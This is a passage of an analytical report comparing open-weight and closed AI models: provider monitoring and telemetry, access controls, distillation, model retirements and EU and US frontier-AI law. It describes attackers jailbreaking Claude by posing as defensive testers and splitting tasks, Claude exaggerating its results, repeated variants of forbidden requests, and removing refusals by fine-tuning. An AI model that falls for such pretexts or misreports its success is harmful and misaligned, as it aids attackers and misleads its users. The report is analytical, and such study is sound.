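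Anthropic sells models to companies that make programming tools and also sells programming tools of its own, so those customers have reason to care about what it can see. Anthropic tells users that Clio, its tool for studying usage, looks only for broad patterns and never at a specific customer's behaviour. Its business terms allow it to anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics if the contract permits. None of this shows that Anthropic has copied a customer's product. But a provider can learn something useful without reading a customer's prompts, because its billing records show which customers are growing and which models they prefer. A company that self-hosts an open-weight model doesn't give its supplier this information.

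### Finding and banning accounts

There is stronger evidence that telemetry helps laboratories enforce their rules. Tamkin and colleagues describe a group of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to catch people reselling access to Claude. Laboratories can also ban customers they suspect of distilling their models.

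Anthropic relied on the same reasoning in June 2026, when it began keeping all prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days, including those of businesses that had previously bought zero retention. It explained that some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and that an espionage campaign may look harmless until someone views many requests together. OpenAI agrees that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but says a provider can find them without keeping readable copies.

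Neither company has published enough to show how many attacks this kind of monitoring catches. It lets them ban accounts, but a banned user may open another or switch to an open-weight model.

### The espionage report of November 2025

The most prominent case is the cyberattack over which LeCun accused Anthropic of stoking fear. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group the company named GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes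 exaggerated its success, such as by claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days it investigated, banned the accounts, warned affected organisations, and worked with the authorities.

A victim could have found traces of a break-in on its own network, but only Anthropic had the prompts, the order in which they arrived and the points at which a person stepped in. Its estimate of how much the AI did and its account of how the attackers deceived Claude both rest on those records. Anthropic first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could not check either figure.

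Security researchers asked for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Companies that report hacking campaigns commonly publish them. Anthropic's report contained none, and it didn't name the victims. It described the stages of the attack and the general types of tool used, which helped readers understand the method but didn't let them test the claim or search for the same attackers.

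Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold back, such as protecting victims or a continuing investigation. Publishing the report was partly against Anthropic's interest, since the company admitted that a hostile group had used its product for weeks. But Anthropic was also advertising how capable Claude was and how useful its own monitoring could be. It is reasonable to believe the campaign took place and to be less sure about the 80 to 90% figure. An independent investigator with access to the logs could settle much of this.

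Anthropic has continued to publish such reports. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, tags the November report with one group and Anthropic's September 2026 report with 37. The increase could mean that there are more attackers, that Anthropic has become better at finding them, or that it now reports more of what it finds.

Anthropic has also given some outsiders limited access. In August 2026 it acknowledged that data on real use of AI is "concentrated in a handful of labs". It had let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people had delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of the conversations it studied. Anthropic had no right to block findings merely because they were inconvenient. However, it paid for the analysis runs, and the researchers saw only categories and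 percentages. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards. The public can learn a lot about ordinary use from studies on these terms, but such a study could not have verified the espionage report.

### Courts, governments and dissidents

The privacy objection is that once a provider has stored a conversation, other people may be able to demand it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API records it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the records as evidence. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and limited access to a small legal and security team. Its duty to keep new records ended that September, but a judge later upheld an order requiring it to give the plaintiffs 20 million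 conversations with identifying details removed.

As the defendant, OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, but its users had relied on a promise of deletion that it could not keep. Customers with zero-retention contracts were exempt.

Governments can make similar demands. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms let them keep data for longer when the law requires it. For a dissident or a journalist's source, the account details may be as dangerous as the conversation, since they can include a name, a location, a payment record or proof of identity. The risk depends largely on which government is asking and whether the company has to obey it. A model running on the person's own laptop leaves no record with any provider, though the police can still seize the laptop. A model small enough to run on it will also be weaker than the best closed ones.

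Closed laboratories say they can protect privacy without releasing their weights. Their oldest method is the zero-retention contract. In June 2026, Anthropic removed this option for its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted that rule with OpenAI's decision in August to keep offering zero retention. Anthropic partly reversed its policy in September, a change that CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed to pressure from business customers. As of November, according to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models for a limited time and may withdraw it. OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero retention on particular models for particular customers.

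The arrangement meant to replace it keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated checks that run on a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer's security staff, without requiring an Anthropic employee to read anything. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," one bank told the company. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected violation but not the text. In both systems the provider's software still has to scan the conversations, so the customer has to trust that software.

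These protections mostly benefit large organisations. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 business customers, including the largest US banks, and OpenAI must approve each customer that wants zero retention. An activist with an ordinary ChatGPT account can use a temporary chat, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

Laboratories also argue that they mostly study people in aggregate, as Clio does. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested how well this protects privacy, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats. It assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the pool and already knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. In up to 65% of cases, the attacker could recover the target's medical history from the published summaries, and the attacker's confident answers were almost always right. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the pool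 was larger.

Anthropic accepted that the attack posed some risk but questioned how practical it would be. Auditors from Imperial College London could not identify anyone in the data from Anthropic's research pilot. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, and that only a system with a mathematical privacy guarantee would be enough. Their experiment shows that removing names and grouping similar chats protects users less than a provider might hope, though it doesn't show that anyone has exposed a real Claude user this way.

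### What open-weight developers never see

A developer that only publishes weights can count downloads and read bug reports and public comments, but it receives nothing from self-hosted copies. If a hosting company runs the model, that company has the records and need not share them. The developer therefore can't tell how many people have removed the model's refusals, which harmless questions it still refuses, or whether a group like GTG-1002 is using it. OpenAI can study how people use ChatGPT in great detail, but it can't study gpt-oss in the same detail when it runs on other people's machines.

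Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can learn from customers of their paid services, but those customers may differ from people who self-host, some of whom do so because their work is sensitive. Public collections of conversations only partly make up for the missing data on self-hosted use. Anthropic had outside researchers try their questions on one such collection, WildChat. It found that some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, because people use WildChat more casually.

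This also makes it hard to compare the misuse of open and closed models. Closed laboratories publish cases from their own logs, but nobody holds a central log for a downloaded model. A count of published cases would therefore make closed models look worse, even if criminals used open ones just as often. Anthropic called its case the first *reported* AI-run espionage campaign, and an earlier one run on a self-hosted model might have gone undetected.

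## How do laboratories decide who may use a closed model?

Every query to a closed model passes through machines that the laboratory or its partners run, so the laboratory can decide who gets an answer. It writes the terms of use, checks customers' identities, chooses which software may connect and decides when to retire a model. Laboratories defend these controls as ways to prevent misuse, ration computing power or protect their business. Several of these reasons often apply to the same decision, and outsiders can rarely tell which mattered most.

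### Terms against building competitors

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. On 1 August 2025 it announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access for breaking its terms. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's release. OpenAI replied that it had only been comparing models and improving safety, as the whole industry does. Anthropic said OpenAI could keep access for those two purposes, so the dispute was about what else OpenAI's staff had done with Claude, and neither company published records that would settle it. Crouse mentions no notice period. The harm to OpenAI was probably small, since it had strong models of its own and released GPT-5 six days after the announcement.

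In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also lost access to Claude. Its staff had been using the model through Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several laboratories, and learned of the cutoff when Claude stopped responding. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". A laboratory can evidently block one company's employees even when they buy access through a third party.

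The clause's literal wording covers many more customers than Anthropic has cut off. Anthropic sells a programming tool, so any customer that builds one is arguably making a competing product. Such a customer's access depends partly on Anthropic choosing not to enforce the clause.

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding start-up Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to the company. Windsurf, which Kantrowitz raised with Amodei, did not yet belong to OpenAI. It had less than a week's notice and said it had always been willing to pay. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," said Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

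Windsurf looked for Claude capacity from other hosts and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its product by a quarter. It also ended direct access to Claude for free users, who could still use it with their own API keys. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company, includes a 16 July update saying that all paid users now had Claude Sonnet 4. By then the OpenAI deal had collapsed, so Kaplan's main objection no longer applied.

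### Checks on identity and ownership

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might have to verify themselves before using some of its upcoming models. Verification required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. Singh (2025) reports that OpenAI's stated aim was to reduce unsafe use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) adds that some organisations might not qualify.

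By October 2026, the rules had become more demanding, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* also provided for checking businesses against official registration or tax records. Nobody can manually override a failed result, and OpenAI won't give further details of a decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal. Those who fail keep the access they already had, and those who pass may still need separate approval for a particular model. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that the verification company had accepted the team's documents in August 2025 but OpenAI had still refused access, so the team was turning to competitors. OpenAI's rules allow this, though a single post can't show how common it is.

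Anthropic started asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks help the company prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal duties. A user may have to show a passport or similar document and take a selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, stores. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users feared Anthropic would use their data for other purposes, which the company denies. The checks may well deter people who open accounts in false names, but they also exclude anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous.

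Because a passport doesn't show who owns the holder's employer, in September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not sell Claude, such as China, wherever the company itself operates. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that China can compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to build military applications or train rival models. Since the rule considers only ownership, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore loses access even if it has done none of these things. The announcement mentions no grace period.

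An Anthropic executive estimated the revenue lost by barring Chinese-owned entities in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for 15 years, expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest because Chinese groups were already choosing domestic models. Both could be right if the customers Anthropic lost could replace Claude fairly easily. China's foreign ministry said it opposed the "politicisation" of technology and trade.

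### Limits on outside software

Anthropic sells Claude by the token through its API and by subscription for a flat monthly fee, which was up to $200 at the start of 2026. Many programmers had connected their subscriptions to outside tools that run Claude as an agent, calling the model repeatedly to work through a long task with little supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts a full day's work by one such tool, OpenClaw, at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices. At those prices, a heavy user could use several months' worth of subscription fees in a day.

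In January 2026 Anthropic blocked OpenCode, another of these tools, from using subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that unauthorised tools caused faults Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Automatic filters also banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic began reversing those bans. Programmers discussing the block online thought the real reason was cost. OpenCode immediately launched its own $200 monthly plan. VentureBeat reports that it also said it would work with OpenAI to let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, use their plans inside OpenCode.

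On 4 April Anthropic extended the restriction to OpenClaw, this time citing limited capacity. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. He said that he and an investor had delayed enforcement by a week. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-off credit worth a month's fee and discounts of up to 30% on extra use, but some subscribers reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold.

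Anthropic then backed down in stages. In May it said it would support outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit. Angry subscribers said they were moving to Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). On 15 June Anthropic paused the plan. Outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). The company hasn't said why it changed course, though the risk of losing programmers to Codex seems a likely reason. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still bars developers from routing their customers' requests through subscriptions, and the company reserves the right to enforce this "without prior notice".

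### Distillation and hidden reasoning

The clause against training competing models is aimed at distillation. A developer sends a large set of prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to assign a high probability to each successive token of those answers. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, but an API customer usually sees only the text. Such a customer usually starts with a student that is already a working language model and uses the answers to improve it.

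Distillation can require surprisingly few examples. DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on about 800,000, most of which it had generated with R1. Buying that many answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $60,000 at the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A frontier laboratory may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and has to recover the money through its prices. A competitor that gets part of that ability for $60,000 can charge less, or publish the weights so that any host can undercut the laboratory. The competitor still has to pay for its base model, its own training and its failed experiments, and it can't copy a model that the laboratory hasn't released yet.

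OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of distilling its models to make R1. DeepSeek later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. Both of DeepSeek's statements could be true, since a model can pick up another's habits from the web without anyone querying the other model to get training data. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

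The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the figures are right, DeepSeek, the company people most often associate with distillation, accounted for about 1% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own small models. They might have improved particular skills but are unlikely to explain a whole frontier model. Anthropic identified the companies from its own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

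Anthropic calls such campaigns "illicit" because the developers had no authorisation. Critics reply that distillation is a standard technique that laboratories use to make cheap versions of their own models, and that DeepSeek invited others to use it on R1. They also find the complaint somewhat hypocritical, since OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking.

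Opening thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive whatever the person does with the answers. It is harder to argue that a laboratory has a claim to its model's answers that writers did not have to the books and articles the model learned from. A contract binds only the people who accept it. A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms, but a researcher who finds the same answers in a public dataset may never have agreed to them. The laboratories' strongest complaint is therefore about broken terms and false identities, which would not cover every use of their outputs.

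Laboratories also protect themselves by hiding some of a model's output. When OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it hid the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before an answer. Its reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. That text is especially useful to anyone trying to distill the model because it contains worked steps, and Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that other developers find it harder to copy reasoning they can't see. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the decision "a big step backwards" for developers, who could no longer check how a model had handled a complex prompt.

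Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Many newer models return no reasoning by default, but Anthropic charges the same whether or not it shows the reasoning. It encrypts the full text, saying this is to prevent distillation. Honest customers pay for reasoning they can't read because the laboratory can't reliably tell them apart from distillers.

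### Retiring models people rely on

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without advance notice, though API customers kept access to them. When someone opened an old conversation, ChatGPT switched it to the nearest GPT-5 model. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu by choosing a model for them.

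Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that users protested at once and some cancelled their subscriptions. Altman announced the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He made no such offer to people on the free plan.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the protest hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can learn from them why people were angry, but not how many were.

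After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it could still get answers from another model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever one the user had picked. OpenAI had a safety reason for switching, because it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. For a user in distress, the switch might prevent harm or might interrupt a source of comfort.

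OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said newer models now had the warmth people had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Because OpenAI had promised to restore the model only to paying users, that figure may understate demand among those who could choose it. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

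Moving to the API only partly solved the problem. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the company still offered a fixed version from November 2024, but none that matched the later model. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign and concluded that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for the people who used it. If OpenAI had published the weights, users could have kept the exact version they preferred, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model from people it was harming.

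### Separate tiers for the strongest models

In 2026, Anthropic sold its most powerful model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to the general public, with safeguards that block some requests. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to a limited group. Anthropic kept both forms when it released version 5.2 in November. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and everyone else can use Fable.

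Anthropic checks who is asking to use a model because the same skill can help both an attacker and a defender. A bank's security team needs a model that will look for weaknesses in the bank's software, but a thief could make the same request. Checking lets Anthropic help the bank without offering the same service to everyone. It set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations its Mythos model for defensive work, and in 2026 it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

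The split took nothing away from existing users, so they didn't need notice. But a small security firm that Anthropic turns down has to compete with firms that have Mythos, and Anthropic both sells the model and judges the applications. Open-weight developers can't maintain this arrangement for long, because users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### When can a customer switch?

A laboratory's refusal matters less to a customer who has another model ready. OpenClaw works with Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and OpenAI's models, so its users could change supplier without changing tools. They might still have to rewrite prompts tuned to Claude and check that the new model worked as well. Windsurf also offered several models, but its customers wanted Claude, and it had to discount Gemini to get through the shortage.

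Short notice makes switching harder. Windsurf said other hosts had some Claude capacity, but not enough to meet demand within days. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but that promise didn't cover Windsurf, which lost access to models that Anthropic kept selling to others. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool and customer workflow that used them and consider rerouting it. Companies that had already tested a second model could reroute them much faster. An open-weight model is a particularly secure backup because its developer can't withdraw it.

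Switching is hardest when no one else sells what the customer wants. No competitor could offer GPT-4o, and an applicant whom Anthropic rejects for Mythos has to find a rival with similar abilities and looser rules. Accumulated data, such as a year of ChatGPT conversations, can also tie people to a service. Wu cites Engels, who argues that customers who can't take their data with them have less power to negotiate when a service changes.

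Laboratories also lose money when they turn customers away, and large groups of customers have used the threat of that loss to bargain. Anthropic accepted the loss of its Chinese-owned customers, but it paused its charges for outside tools about a month after subscribers threatened to leave. When users protested the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored it within days, and they kept access for another six months.

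## Which compliance rules apply to open and closed models?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most powerful general-purpose models, and all four laws apply to developers whether or not they publish their models' weights. Only the EU law has an exemption for open models, and a developer loses it once its model is large enough. The US federal government has relied instead on orders, voluntary commitments and a review programme whose terms it hasn't published.

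The four laws sort models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, so it knows which rules it will face.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video, though there are exceptions. Posting weights for download counts as offering a model, as does selling access through an API.

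The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public is exempt from both documentation requirements. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

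Many open-weight models don't qualify. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the Commission adds that this must be "without monetisation". The Kimi K3 and Llama 4 licences restrict some companies, so neither model probably qualifies. A model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence should qualify, although a developer that also sells access to the same model may have to show that people can get it for free.

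The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Under Recital 104 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt such a model.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the best models and poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* and the Commission's FAQ, those duties include testing the model against deliberate attacks, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting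 the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and the higher figure applies under Article 101 of the Act.

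Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta, then best known for its open-weight Llama models, refused to sign the code in July 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mistral, which also releases open-weight models, signed. Meta still has to comply with the Act, and under Article 53 a company that doesn't follow the code has to satisfy the Commission by other means. By refusing, Meta also gave up the Commission's offer to treat signatories' incomplete compliance in the first year as good faith.

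### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains such a model, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

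Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

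Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to incidents. They must summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and tell the state, normally every three months, about risks from their internal use of frontier models.

New York's version was once much harsher. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the New York State Senate, also requires large frontier developers to file a statement naming their main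 owners and to share the cost of running the programme.

Illinois has a similar filing rule and also requires audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Neither of the other states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

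| Law | Compute threshold | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 10^25 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
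| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the state laws exempts open-weight models. All three define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing weights. New York exempts academic research at its own universities, whether or not they release the results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach any developer whose models people in these states can use. In principle, that includes a Chinese developer whose weights are on a public download site, although a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

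### Three developers compared

A closed laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue and a new model trained with 2×10^26 operations would have every duty described above. In Europe it must document, test and secure the model. In California it must publish its framework and risk assessments. From January it must also file with New York and Illinois, with an Illinois audit following in 2028.

A start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 3×10^25 operations and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. It has no duties under the three state laws, because its model is below a third of their threshold. In Europe, the model is at three times the systemic-risk threshold, so the start-up loses the open-source exemption and has the same kinds of duty as the closed laboratory. If it had stopped training at 9×10^24 operations, it would have needed only a copyright policy and a summary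 of its training data, unless the Commission designated the model. Its best hope may be to persuade the Commission that the model is well behind the frontier.

If the start-up later trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the states would treat the company as a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the main fines in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers.

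A third firm downloads the start-up's model and fine-tunes it for insurance claims. The Commission regards a firm that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, that threshold would be 10^25 operations. Ten hours of fine-tuning on a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would use 3.6×10^19 operations, less than 1/200,000 of the threshold. The firm therefore has no duties as a model provider, though other parts of the AI Act may apply to its insurance product.

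The state laws don't apply to it either. Even if the original model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, California and New York count only the computing power a developer itself used. Illinois's definition is less explicit, but a court would probably read it the same way.

| Rules | Closed laboratory | Start-up releasing weights | Firm fine-tuning them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All duties, including those for systemic risk | All duties, unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk | None as a model provider |
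| California | All duties for large frontier developers | None | None |
| New York and Illinois | The same, plus filing and fees; audits in Illinois | None | None |
| Federal review | Reportedly covered if its model is state of the art | Reportedly excluded | Reportedly excluded |

### Duties that depend on control of the model

LeCun complained in 2025 that strict rules would shut out open models. One test of his claim is whether a developer could still comply with these laws after publishing its weights.

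An open-weight developer could comply with most of the state duties. It can test a model, write a framework, publish a transparency report and let an auditor inspect its records before anyone downloads the model. The drafters also seem to have considered open release, because the security practices that a framework must describe are for "unreleased" weights. Deliberately publishing the weights therefore doesn't break the rule.

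The state laws require developers to report incidents but not to monitor for them. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts no later than when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. A developer that never sees its users' queries can comply by reporting what it hears from researchers, victims or the press. Its reports will be later and less complete than a closed laboratory's, so the states will learn less about open models even if every developer obeys the law.

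Large developers need to be careful about what they promise, because the states can fine them for failing to follow their own frameworks. A closed laboratory can promise to ban dangerous users or roll back a faulty model. An open-weight developer couldn't keep those promises, but it could promise to test more before release and to publish corrected versions.

The EU's rules for systemic risk depend more on the provider's control over its model. A provider must track serious incidents, propose corrective measures and reduce risks from the model's use. Its duty to prevent theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download for free, though the duty could still protect them before release. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A closed laboratory can do so within hours, while the start-up could only take down its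 download page and warn hosts.

The New York and Illinois laws also leave it unclear whether hosts can be penalized. Both require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, but their penalty clauses refer to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without one, and neither law defines "large frontier model." The clauses probably apply only to the developers who have to file, but a cloud company running downloaded weights would still want a lawyer to check.

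### Compliance costs and revenue

The laws include fines but no estimates of compliance costs, so comparing those costs with revenue requires some assumptions. If documentation, testing and legal advice for the EU rules cost $2 million a year, that would be 5% of the start-up's revenue and 0.01% of the laboratory's. The laboratory may spend more because it has more models to test, but much of the work is the same for a company of any size.

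The maximum EU fine is even more uneven. For the laboratory, it would be $600 million, or 3% of revenue. Three per cent of the start-up's revenue is only $1.2 million, so the €15 million figure would apply instead, which is more than a third of its annual revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to fine a small company that much for a first mistake, but investors may still worry.

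The start-up would also have spent heavily before it had any regulatory obligations. If a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 3×10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million. Under these assumptions, compliance would cost about a twentieth as much as training. That is still a real burden for a start-up, but the cost of computing is a much larger barrier to small companies building models of this size.

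The state fines are tiny for the largest laboratories. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 million covers about a quarter of an hour of spending. The laws may influence such a company more through bad publicity or the risk of a lawsuit from the attorney general than through the fine itself.

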